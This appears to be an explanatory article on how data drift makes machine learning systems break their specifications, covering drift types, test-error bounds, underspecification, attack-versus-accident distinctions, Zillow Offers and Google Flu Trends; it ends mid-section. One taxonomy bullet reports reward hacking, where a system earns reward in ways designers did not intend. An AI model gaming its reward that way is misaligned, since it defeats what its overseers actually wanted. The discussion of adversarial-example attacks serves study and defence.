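# How ordinary data drift can make a machine learning system violate its specification without any attacker

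## What it means for drift to break a specification

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect past cases, each consisting of an input (a scan, a sentence, a week of search queries) and a label, the correct answer for that input. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The engineers then test the model on cases they held back from training and put it into service if it does well enough.

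Once deployed, the system works on operational data, the inputs it receives in use, and these change as the world changes. Hospitals buy new scanners, and people change what they type into search engines. Sooner or later the operational data differ from the training data. Engineers call this difference drift, whether it comes suddenly or slowly, and it can make a system fail even though it passed all its tests. No one has to intend the failure, whereas in an attack someone chooses the inputs or tampers with the data to cause it.

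### Specification, training regime and generalisation

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that someone can check whether it did. For example, a specification might require that at least half of the alarms in any month concern patients who have the disease, which a hospital can check by counting the alarms. "Help doctors find sick patients" is not a specification because it is too vague to check.

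The training regime is the range of conditions in which the training data give good reason to expect correct behaviour. Its boundary is rarely sharp. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses a collection of satellite images in which the training pictures date from 2002 to 2013 and a later set of test pictures dates from 2016 to 2018. The date alone does not determine whether a later picture lies inside the training regime. A picture of an airport runway probably does, but a picture of a type of building that hardly existed in 2010 probably does not.

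Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. Reading one more X-ray from the same hospital and reading the first X-ray from another country both count, but the second is much harder. Ordinary testing measures the easier kind. A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs, and Miller and colleagues point out that a small test error certifies future performance only on new samples from exactly the training distribution. Training on exactly the distribution that the system will meet is often hard or impossible.

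Drift violates a specification only when the change matters to the task and the resulting errors breach the specification. Plenty of drift does no harm, since a model may generalise well to the changed data.

### Three kinds of drift

P denotes the distribution of the training and test data, and Q denotes that of the operational data. For an input x with correct answer y, P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each answer is the correct one, P(y|x) how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input, and P(x|y) how often each input occurs among cases that share an answer. The joint distribution of inputs and answers, P(x, y), equals both P(x)·P(y|x) and P(y)·P(x|y). Drift of any kind means that Q(x, y) ≠ P(x, y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the usual classification in these terms, sorting drift by which factor has changed.

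In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so Q(x) ≠ P(x), but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, so Q(y|x) = P(y|x). For example, a delivery robot trained on dry streets may encounter snow for the first time, but a pedestrian covered in snow is still a pedestrian. The model can still make errors because it only approximates P(y|x). Training made that approximation good where there were plenty of examples, but elsewhere it could be anything.

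In label shift, the label frequencies change (Q(y) ≠ P(y)), but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same (Q(x|y) = P(x|y)). When flu season ends, fewer patients have flu, but those who do are as likely to cough as before.

Concept drift changes the correct answer for the same input, so Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of tax law, where Parliament changes a rule and a return that complied last year no longer does.

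Label shift also alters P(y|x), because a cough in January is more likely to mean flu than the same cough in July. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes concept drift from label shift by the fact that concept drift changes P(x|y) as well. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes products A and B in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then improves product A, whose defect rate falls to 5%. The mix of products P(x) stays the same, but P(y|x) changes for A. P(x|y) changes too, because product A now accounts for a third of the defective items, whereas label shift alone would have left its share at half.

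Terms for drift vary between papers. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, and "class drift" for a change in P(y|x). Real drift also tends to involve several kinds of change at once. A hospital that opens a new wing may get older patients, more disease and a new coding scheme in the same month.

The distinction matters because the kinds call for different responses. Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct and more data from the new conditions will help, whereas under concept drift some of the old labels are now wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning method, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that the inputs can have the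 same distribution before and after such a change, which is a problem for any monitor that works without labels.

Webb and colleagues define the magnitude of drift as the distance between the distributions at the start and end of a period, and its path length as the total distance covered in between. Demand for ice cream changes a lot over twelve months but ends up roughly where it began, so its drift has a long path length and a small magnitude. Someone who compared only this June with last June would find almost no drift, and would be wrong to conclude that a model fitted to June data will work in December.

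### What a test result guarantees

Suppose that engineers fix a model, draw n cases independently from P, and count the errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the measured error can lie from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|measured error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the right-hand side is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. So if a model got 2% of its test cases wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error is below 3.4%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a coin toss.

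The formula holds only if the engineers did not tune the model on the test cases and the cases are independent, which 10,000 video frames from a single drive are not. Most importantly, "true error" here means error under P, and the formula does not include the operational distribution Q. Quadrupling the test set to 40,000 cases halves the margin to 0.7 points, but if all the cases come from last summer, it adds no information about the model's error next winter.

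To say something about Q one needs a measure of how far it lies from P. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no cases in common. For any loss between 0 and 1, such as counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0,

error in use ≤ error in testing + TV(P, Q),

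where both errors are true averages and P and Q are the joint distributions over inputs and answers. The proof is short. Divide the operational cases into a part that the test distribution also covers, at the same frequency, and an excess that it does not. Errors in the shared part cannot add up to more than the error in testing. About the excess one has no information, so one assumes that the model gets every case wrong. The excess makes up exactly TV(P, Q) of the whole.

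That worst-case assumption is why the bound so seldom reassures anyone. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, work through an example with two partly overlapping distributions whose total variation distance is about 0.62. A model with 2% error in testing could then, for all the bound rules out, have 64% error in use. (Some authors define the distance as twice this quantity. On that definition the simplest published form of the bound goes above 100% in the same example, and has no content at all.)

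This problem is worse with rich inputs like images. Suppose a clinic replaces its camera, and every new picture has a faint tint that no old picture had. The old and new pictures don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound rules nothing out, even though the tint may not affect any diagnosis. Total variation counts every difference between two sets of data, whether or not it affects the model's errors.

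Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) made the same complaint in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and added that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from a finite sample when the distributions are arbitrary. They therefore counted only those differences on which models of a given, limited type could disagree. Engineers can estimate this narrower distance from inputs without labels. But the resulting bound also includes the combined error, on old and new data together, of the best single model of that type. This term is large if no such model does well on both, as can happen under concept drift, and nobody can check it without labels from the new conditions. Siry and colleagues add that modern networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels, so limiting the type of model to such networks probably excludes few differences.

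A test score gives a tight guarantee about a system's performance under conditions like those of the test, but the theory provides only a very loose one for other conditions.

### Two ways to miss a violation

Even an excellent estimate of average error can fail to reveal that a system violates its specification. The two examples below are invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

A hospital installs an alarm for a disease. The alarm goes off for 90% of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who do not (its specificity). The specification requires that at least half of all alarms be true. During testing, 20% of patients have the disease. Later the hospital uses the alarm on a wider group, of whom only 2% have the disease. The counts per 1,000 patients are as follows.

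| | Disease in 20% | Disease in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 16% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

Prevalence has fallen while the model and the way the disease looks have stayed the same, so this is pure label shift. With fewer sick patients, the system raises fewer true alarms, while the much larger healthy group still produces false ones. The system just meets its specification at a prevalence of 10% and violates it below that.

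In the bottom row, overall accuracy is 90% both before and after the drift, so a manager who watched it would see no change. The total variation bound would not help either. The distance between the two joint distributions is 0.18, so the bound allows an error of up to 28%, while the actual error is still 10%. The system nevertheless violates its specification, because the specification concerns the share of alarms that are true, and no bound on average error over all patients controls that share.

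In the other example, a model makes errors in 2% of cases under familiar conditions and in 60% under a new condition that was missing from the test data. If 1% of operational cases are of the new kind, the average error is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 2.6%. Total variation gives an informative bound here, because a distance of 0.01 limits the average error to 3%. But if the specification allows at most 5% error in each condition the system meets, the error rate in the new condition is twelve times the limit, even though the average is below 5%. An auditor who labelled 1,000 operational cases would expect about 26 errors, compared with 20 at the old rate, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Sorting the errors by condition would make the problem hard to miss, because about six of the ten cases in the new condition would be wrong.

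If the specification had required only an average error below 5%, the system would not have violated it, which is a reason to write specifications carefully. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe weaknesses in the remaining 1%. A standard test gives every case the same weight, so it is least sensitive to rare cases and ignores how much harm each mistake does. It scores a car the same whether the car misreads a stop sign on an empty road or with a cyclist crossing.

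### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

So far this section has treated the model as fixed, but training could have produced many others. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and no other animal does, a model that responds to the shape of a cow and a model that responds to grass would both do very well in testing, because the test photographs come from the same collection. Nothing in the data favours either model, but the one that responds to grass would fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) studies why models learn to rely on features such as backgrounds, which are correlated with the label only in the training data, even in tasks so easy that one would expect them to learn the right features.

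This situation is called underspecification. It concerns what the training data and procedure determine, so it can occur even when the system's specification is perfectly clear. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it as the gap between the information a dataset provides and the information the task requires.

A large Google study, released as a preprint in November 2020, brought the term into wide use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In one experiment, they trained the same image classifier, a ResNet-50 network, fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines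 the network's starting values and the order in which it receives the pictures.

On ordinary test pictures, the fifty networks performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The networks generalised badly to pixelation, and the wider spread shows that how badly each one did depended on its random seed, a number no engineer would think to justify. The ordinary test could not have distinguished the better networks from the worse. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for a general audience, reports a similar pattern in larger models pre-trained on 300 million images, and in models that look for diabetic eye disease when the pictures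 come from an unfamiliar type of camera.

Some early evidence on how common this is was reassuring. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. On many pairs of datasets, the two accuracies were almost perfectly correlated once the researchers had rescaled the axes. Models that scored better than others on familiar data reliably did so after the shift too, although accuracy could still drop a good deal for all of them. The benchmark paper *WILDS* (2020) found, after setting aside two datasets with small test groups, that results on unfamiliar data varied between training runs by 2.6 points on average, against 2.0 on familiar data. The paper suggests that the difference may have been small because each training set drew on several sources, such as different hospitals or regions.

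There were exceptions even then. In one alarming case, Miller and colleagues studied models that spot tumour tissue on microscope slides. They found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital. The main change was in how the laboratories stained and photographed the tissue.

More recent work has weakened these comforting results. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that the tidy relation can result from averaging over very mixed cases, the same problem as with the 2.6% average. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models in one setting and applied them to another, looking for groups of cases where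 the models with the best original scores went wrong. The team took care to separate these from cases that are simply hard. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test collections do not include the changes that would make a bad shortcut fail, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model has no such shortcut.

Random seeds still matter in current systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model, using 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings and six seeds. On held-out audiobooks, the six versions differed by 0.04 points in word error rate, the standard measure of transcription mistakes. On Common Voice, another set of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. Six runs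 is a small sample, but three runs of a model four times as large showed a similar pattern, differing by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, argues that variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to declare one model better than another. The usual error bars do not include this variation. Ginjala and colleagues found that for Black speakers, the group their speech recogniser served worst, word error rates spanned 4.68 points across seeds, while the conventional 95% interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide.

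More varied training data seem to help, as *WILDS* had suggested. When Ginjala and colleagues trained on 460 hours of speech, the choice of seed affected the gaps between groups of speakers more than a deliberate change in how strongly the system compresses audio did in 23 of 30 comparisons. When they enlarged the training set to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, this was true in only 6. They could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, although going from 100 to 460 hours by adding only clean speech had increased the spread between seeds.

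## How accidental failure differs from attack

Much of the research on machine learning failures concerns attacks rather than accidents. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) counted more than 200 papers on deliberate attacks from the previous two years. It was written to catalogue both kinds of failure together. It defines an intentional failure as one caused by an active adversary trying to subvert the system, whether to make it misclassify something, to recover private training data or to steal the model. An unintentional failure happens when a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

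The catalogue has eleven kinds of attack and six kinds of unintentional failure:

- **Reward hacking.** A system that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward finds a way to earn the reward that its designers did not want.
- **Side effects.** Such a system damages its surroundings on the way to its goal. A robot with the job of moving a box knocks over a vase in its path.
- **Distributional shift.** A system works in one environment and cannot adapt to another. Two programs learned to avoid lava in a simulated world, then failed when the testers moved the lava slightly.
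- **Natural adversarial examples.** An input that nobody has altered fools the system. Researchers find these by searching for cases that it gets wrong.
- **Common corruption.** Fog, noise, tilting or a change in brightness causes errors.
- **Incomplete testing.** The engineers never tried the system in the conditions where people use it. They may have prepared for a doctored stop sign but not for one that the wind has knocked down.

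The last four categories can all involve drift, and one incident can belong to several of them. Fog, for example, is both a corruption and a distribution shift, and it is also a testing gap if nobody tested the system in it. The phrase "formally correct" fits reward hacking, where the system does collect the reward, better than it fits drift, where a classifier that mistakes a bus in fog for a lorry is wrong.

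Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that law and policy needed the division between attacks and accidents because lawyers and software developers who were shown machine learning failures tended to think of traditional attacks, such as the theft of data from a server. But in seven of the eleven attacks they list, the attacker does not violate access controls in the traditional sense. Someone who submits a doctored X-ray uses the system as an ordinary customer would, so a law against unauthorised access may not cover them. For cases where someone tampers with a model in a public repository, Siva Kumar and colleagues ask whether US computer-crime law would apply, whether the repository had a duty to check the model, and whether a developer who used it in good faith is liable for the damage. An accident has no attacker, so the only questions are about the people who built and ran the system.

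As a result, Microsoft now has its engineers work through a list of possible threats before they release a machine learning system. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced a successor for systems that act on a user's behalf.

### Probability and reach

Accidental failure differs from attack technically, whatever anyone intended. Let E, the error set, be the set of inputs that a system gets wrong. Under drift, the error rate is Q(E), the probability that an input drawn from the operational distribution Q falls in E. The harm therefore depends on how often operational inputs fall in the error set, whatever its size.

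Attackers choose from the inputs they can produce rather than drawing from Q, and they succeed if even one of those inputs is in E. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write d(x, E) for the distance from an input x to the nearest error. An attacker who can move x by up to ε succeeds whenever d(x, E) ≤ ε.

If Q(E) is one in a billion and the system handles a million inputs a day, its operator can expect one error every thousand days. But an attacker who finds an input in E can submit it a thousand times in an afternoon. Conversely, a snowstorm, which no attacker can cause, can make inputs in E common.

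### How far away the nearest error is

Ford and colleagues connected the two quantities for one simple kind of drift, random noise in pictures. A computer stores a picture as a list of n numbers, and Gaussian noise of size σ adds to each number an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose a system classifies a clean picture correctly but misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of it, and suppose the boundary of the error set is flat in the space of all possible pictures.

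Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry a picture across it. In any single direction, Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, however large n is. If the wall stands at distance d, the chance of crossing it is therefore the chance that a bell-curve variable comes out more than d/σ standard deviations above its mean. Setting that chance equal to the error rate μ gives

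d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. For μ = 0.01 it is −2.33, so the nearest error lies 2.33σ away.

Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of n directions has a typical total length of σ√n, by Pythagoras' theorem. A colour picture 224 pixels square, a common size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so the typical length is about 388σ. A typical noisy copy is therefore some 167 times farther from the original picture than the nearest error is. An attacker who knows the direction of that error could reach it by changing each number by only 0.006σ. Random noise almost never produces such a direct change, because it is spread over 150,528 directions and only one leads straight to the error. Ford and colleagues give figures for smaller pictures of 3,072 numbers. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance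 of 0.23 and a typical noisy copy is at 5.54.

The calculation assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have. To see how much this matters, the researchers used a standard attack algorithm to search for errors near test pictures. Most of the distances it found were close to the formula's predictions, though they could be overestimates because a search may miss the nearest error. In one example with σ = 0.08, a network mislabelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a picture as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts the nearest such error at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the researchers let the search stop at any wrong label, it found one at 0.024.

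The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption about shape. For any error set that contains a share μ of the noisy copies, where μ is less than half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a flat wall, the median distance is exactly this value, and no other shape with the same error rate can make it larger.

However, the theorem applies only to noisy copies and guarantees nothing about the clean picture. If a system erred only on the 1% of copies that the noise had moved furthest from the original, a typical noisy copy would be about 1.6σ from an error, well within the theorem's limit, while the clean picture would be roughly 390σ from one. The evidence that clean pictures are vulnerable in practice comes from the searches.

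### One problem or two

Ford and colleagues conclude that researchers on attacks and researchers on corrupted data are working on essentially the same problem. Both study the set of inputs that a model gets wrong. Corruption researchers measure how large this set is, while attack researchers measure how close it comes to a given input, and under Gaussian noise each quantity constrains the other. Ford and colleagues argue that a model that makes errors in random noise is already insecure, because an attacker can search for those errors deliberately.

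Their training experiments partly support this. When they added noise to the training pictures of an ImageNet classifier, its average accuracy over a range of corruptions rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. Adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on the attacks that currently defeat it, also improved overall results on smaller pictures. The team also tested several published defences that other researchers had since broken. None improved accuracy in noise, so a quick test with random noise would have raised suspicion about all of them.

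The same paper also reports cases where training against small changes reduced accuracy. Training with noise lowered the ImageNet classifier's accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. On smaller images with a severe loss of contrast, an ordinary model was 85.7% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate. Drift includes far more than small random changes, and a defence against small changes can make a system worse at handling other kinds of drift.

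The main reason to distinguish accidental failure from attack is what happens after a repair. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe attack and defence as a game and ask who moves first. If attackers commit to a method that does not depend on the defender's model, their inputs follow a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples and train on them, which makes the attack a kind of drift. If attackers can study the model before choosing a method, there is no fixed distribution to learn, because they can adapt to each new model. For example, several programs meant to detect doctored inputs seemed to work until other researchers designed attacks with those detectors in mind.

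A repair that removes 99% of the error set's probability under Q will cut accidental errors by 99%, provided Q does not change. Adding pictures of snow to the training data, for example, does not change the snow the system will encounter. But an attacker who can search for the remaining errors may find one almost as easily as before.

Accidental failures and attacks share the same geometry, but different processes select the inputs. An operator's next step should depend on whether an attacker will adapt to the repair.

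### Telling them apart from the evidence

An operator who sees errors rising seldom knows the cause. Asking who gains from them helps, but isn't conclusive. If a spam filter starts letting messages through and nearly all of them advertise the same pills, somebody has probably worked out how to get past it. Errors from a dirty camera lens favour no one in particular. However, accidental errors can also benefit someone, as when a mistake in a trade loses money for one side and the other side gains it, and a saboteur may gain nothing that the operator can see.

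Timing is often the best clue that a failure is accidental. If errors begin on the day a clinic replaces its camera, the camera is probably the cause. The operator may also have caused the change. Critics of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from search queries, use "blue team" for changes a company makes to its own service and "red team" for outsiders' manipulation of the data. Timing misleads when attackers act during a storm or a holiday rush to hide their activity, and it doesn't help with gradual drift, which has no starting date to match to an event.

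Retraining the system on the cases it got wrong can help engineers tell an accident from an attack. After an accident, those errors should fall and stay down until conditions change again. Attackers who are still trying will look for weaknesses the retraining missed, so the errors tend to come back in a new form. This test can mislead, because repairs also cause new errors, as adversarial training did on low-contrast pictures, and a patient attacker may stop for a month, which makes the repair appear to have worked.

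Inputs sometimes look optimised. One account may send hundreds of nearly identical queries that close in on the point where the answer flips, or a picture may carry a faint pattern that the model is very sensitive to. Yet ordinary file compression can produce much the same effect. A model tested by Ford and colleagues was 57% accurate on very noisy pictures but 10% accurate on compressed versions of them, although a person can hardly see the difference. In one case, compression changed the label from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

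Real attacks can be crude. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example by whether an adversary supplied it, so the same picture could be an attack in one case and an accident in another. Records of who sent an input and what they tried beforehand are often better evidence of an attack than the input itself.

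### Zillow Offers: self-interest without sabotage

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It made quick cash offers, renovated the houses and resold them. An algorithm estimated what each house was worth, and specialist analysts helped set the offer. A reasonable specification would be that the resale price covers the purchase price and other costs.

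In 2021, US house prices were rising faster than ever. Bloomberg's *Zillow's Zeal to Outbid for Homes Backfires in Flipping Fumble* describes how Zillow changed its algorithms to make higher offers just before the rise slowed. One homeowner in Phoenix sold to Zillow for $531,300 after its rival Opendoor offered about $504,000. Ten days later Zillow listed the house at $505,900, then cut the price to $494,900. Across its roughly 250 listings in Phoenix, Zillow was asking 6% less on average than it had paid.

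The slowdown was concept drift, since the same house now had a different correct price. But the sellers' choices made any error more expensive. In a hypothetical market where every house is worth $400,000 and the algorithm's offers are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or too low, the average error is zero. If owners accept only the high offers, the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. Economists call it adverse selection when the other party's choices leave the buyer with the worse bargains.

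According to Stanford's Graduate School of Business, four economists had already recognized the danger in a December 2020 working paper, which described how home-buying companies must move fast to attract sellers but also predict a house's value accurately. Zhang, Lu and Gui add in *iBuyer vs Agent* that fast offers leave no time for a thorough inspection, so the buyer relies on what the seller reports. A seller who answers honestly and takes the higher of two bids is not attacking the system, though one who hid a leaking roof to raise the algorithm's offer would come close to doing so.

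Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for the third quarter alone, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. On a call with investors that day, Zillow (2021) said its forecasts had been wrong in both directions, with returns swinging from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5% to 7%.

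Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, reports write-downs of $407.9 million and a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million for the segment that contained Zillow Offers. The write-downs are the better measure of overpayment because the segment's loss also includes interest, staff and the cost of closing down, and the same segment had lost $320.3 million in 2020.

The algorithm may not be the only cause. Investors suing the company allege that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to buy more houses, according to court rulings that Zillow (2026) reproduced in a filing to the US Supreme Court. Nobody has proved this, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date. If it is true, a 7% increase would be enough to explain the whole 6% gap in Phoenix. Opendoor's results also suggest that the market was only partly responsible.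 Its margins in Phoenix shrank too, but it still sold houses for more than it paid, according to an analysis reported by Bloomberg.

The timing suggests that the housing market and Zillow's own decision to bid higher caused the failure, and the inputs were ordinary houses. An investigator who considered only who gained would have suspected the sellers. The repair test never took place because Zillow stopped buying.

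### How rules separate the two

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, deals with accidents and attacks in different paragraphs. Drift falls under paragraph 4, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in the environment where the system operates. The paragraph lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures and requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into future inputs.

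Paragraph 5 concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It names manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The word "unauthorised" raises a difficulty that Siva Kumar and colleagues noticed: many attackers are legitimate users who differ from other users only in what they submit.

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, was to apply its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to systems on its list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules were to cover AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. If the later dates apply, Article 15 does not yet bind providers. The Act's separate duties to monitor systems after release are part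 of the same high-risk regime. An algorithm that prices houses for its owner to buy is not on the list of sensitive uses, so a European Zillow Offers would probably fall outside Article 15.

The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law, where the industry has separate standards for accidental failure and attack. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken, because a function is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A typical case is a camera that works perfectly but cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers look for such triggering conditions, estimate the risk they pose, and try to reduce the number of hazardous situations that nobody has identified. The standard does not cover cybersecurity.

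ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Its analysis starts from what an attacker could damage and traces the paths they might take to do it. One way to rate each path is by the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity it requires. These factors describe how hard an attack is to carry out, whereas the analysis under ISO 21448 depends heavily on how often a dangerous situation occurs on the road.

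ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 are both voluntary standards. However, UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU and many other places apply, requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system before new vehicle types can be approved. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they have one. A stop sign knocked down by the wind clearly belongs under ISO 21448. A sticker designed to make cars misread the sign is harder to place, because its maker has a motive and a target but never touches the car's electronics.

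## Google Flu Trends: slow drift in what people search for

Google Flu Trends was a free web service that used people's Google searches to estimate how much flu there was. Google ran it from November 2008 to August 2015. Its errors in the United States are easy to study because a public agency published the correct figure for almost every week.

That agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collects reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers. It publishes the percentage of patient visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These figures came out one to two weeks late, whereas Google could count searches within about a day. The natural specification is that Google's estimate should be close to the percentage the CDC later publishes, though Google never said how close.

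### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe the original model in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They calculated the weekly share of all searches, from 2003 onwards, for each of the 50 million most common US queries. They then fitted a separate small model for each query in each of nine regions, 450 million in all, and ranked the queries by how well they matched CDC figures not used in the fitting. Adding together the top 45 queries gave the best results.

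The final model was a regression with a single input:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε

P is the percentage of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)). When P and Q are small, the equation makes P roughly proportional to Q raised to the power β₁. Anything that raises Q therefore raises the estimate, whether the people searching are ill or only curious.

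Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions. On 42 later weeks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. But the CDC supplied no data for weeks outside the flu season, so the training data excluded summer flu, although the model still produced estimates for those weeks. The researchers also warned that panic among healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could cause a false alert.

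### Too low, then too high

In April 2009, swine flu, a new strain of H1N1 influenza, began spreading in the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with official data over ten flu seasons. From May to August 2009, the national estimates stayed below the level expected without an epidemic. Over the whole spring wave, they showed about 3% of the extra illness in the official figures. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

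Google released a new model on 24 September 2009, with training data that included the first months of the pandemic. According to *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), it used about 160 queries instead of about 40. Searches about complications of flu, such as "pnumonia" (a common misspelling) and "symptoms of bronchitis", made up 48% of the old model's search volume and 17% of the new one's. The share for flu symptoms, such as "fever", rose from 8% to 69%.

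For the spring wave, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model. This is weak evidence of the new model's accuracy, because engineers had fitted it to data from that wave. The autumn wave was a fairer test, and the new model did well nationally, estimating a peak of 7.1% against the official 7.7%.

Then the estimates became too high. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, count 100 overestimates in the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The worst came in the winter of 2012–2013. Google's own account of that winter, *Google Disease Trends* by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives these figures:

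| Week beginning | CDC figure | Google estimate | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.83 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 3.97 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 5.78 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 6.04 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 5.19 |

The official figure peaked in Christmas week and then fell, while Google's estimate kept rising for three more weeks and reached more than double the official figure. Copeland and colleagues say that their main goal was to get the start and peak of the season right, and that the number of cases was generally secondary. The model failed by that standard too, since Olson and colleagues found that it put the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

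### What changed

Some of the original queries probably tracked winter as much as flu. All 45 chosen queries were related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 in the ranking were not, including searches about high-school basketball, which Americans play in winter. With 50 million candidates and 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match well by coincidence. Even medical queries can partly track winter, because people get bronchitis in winter without having flu.

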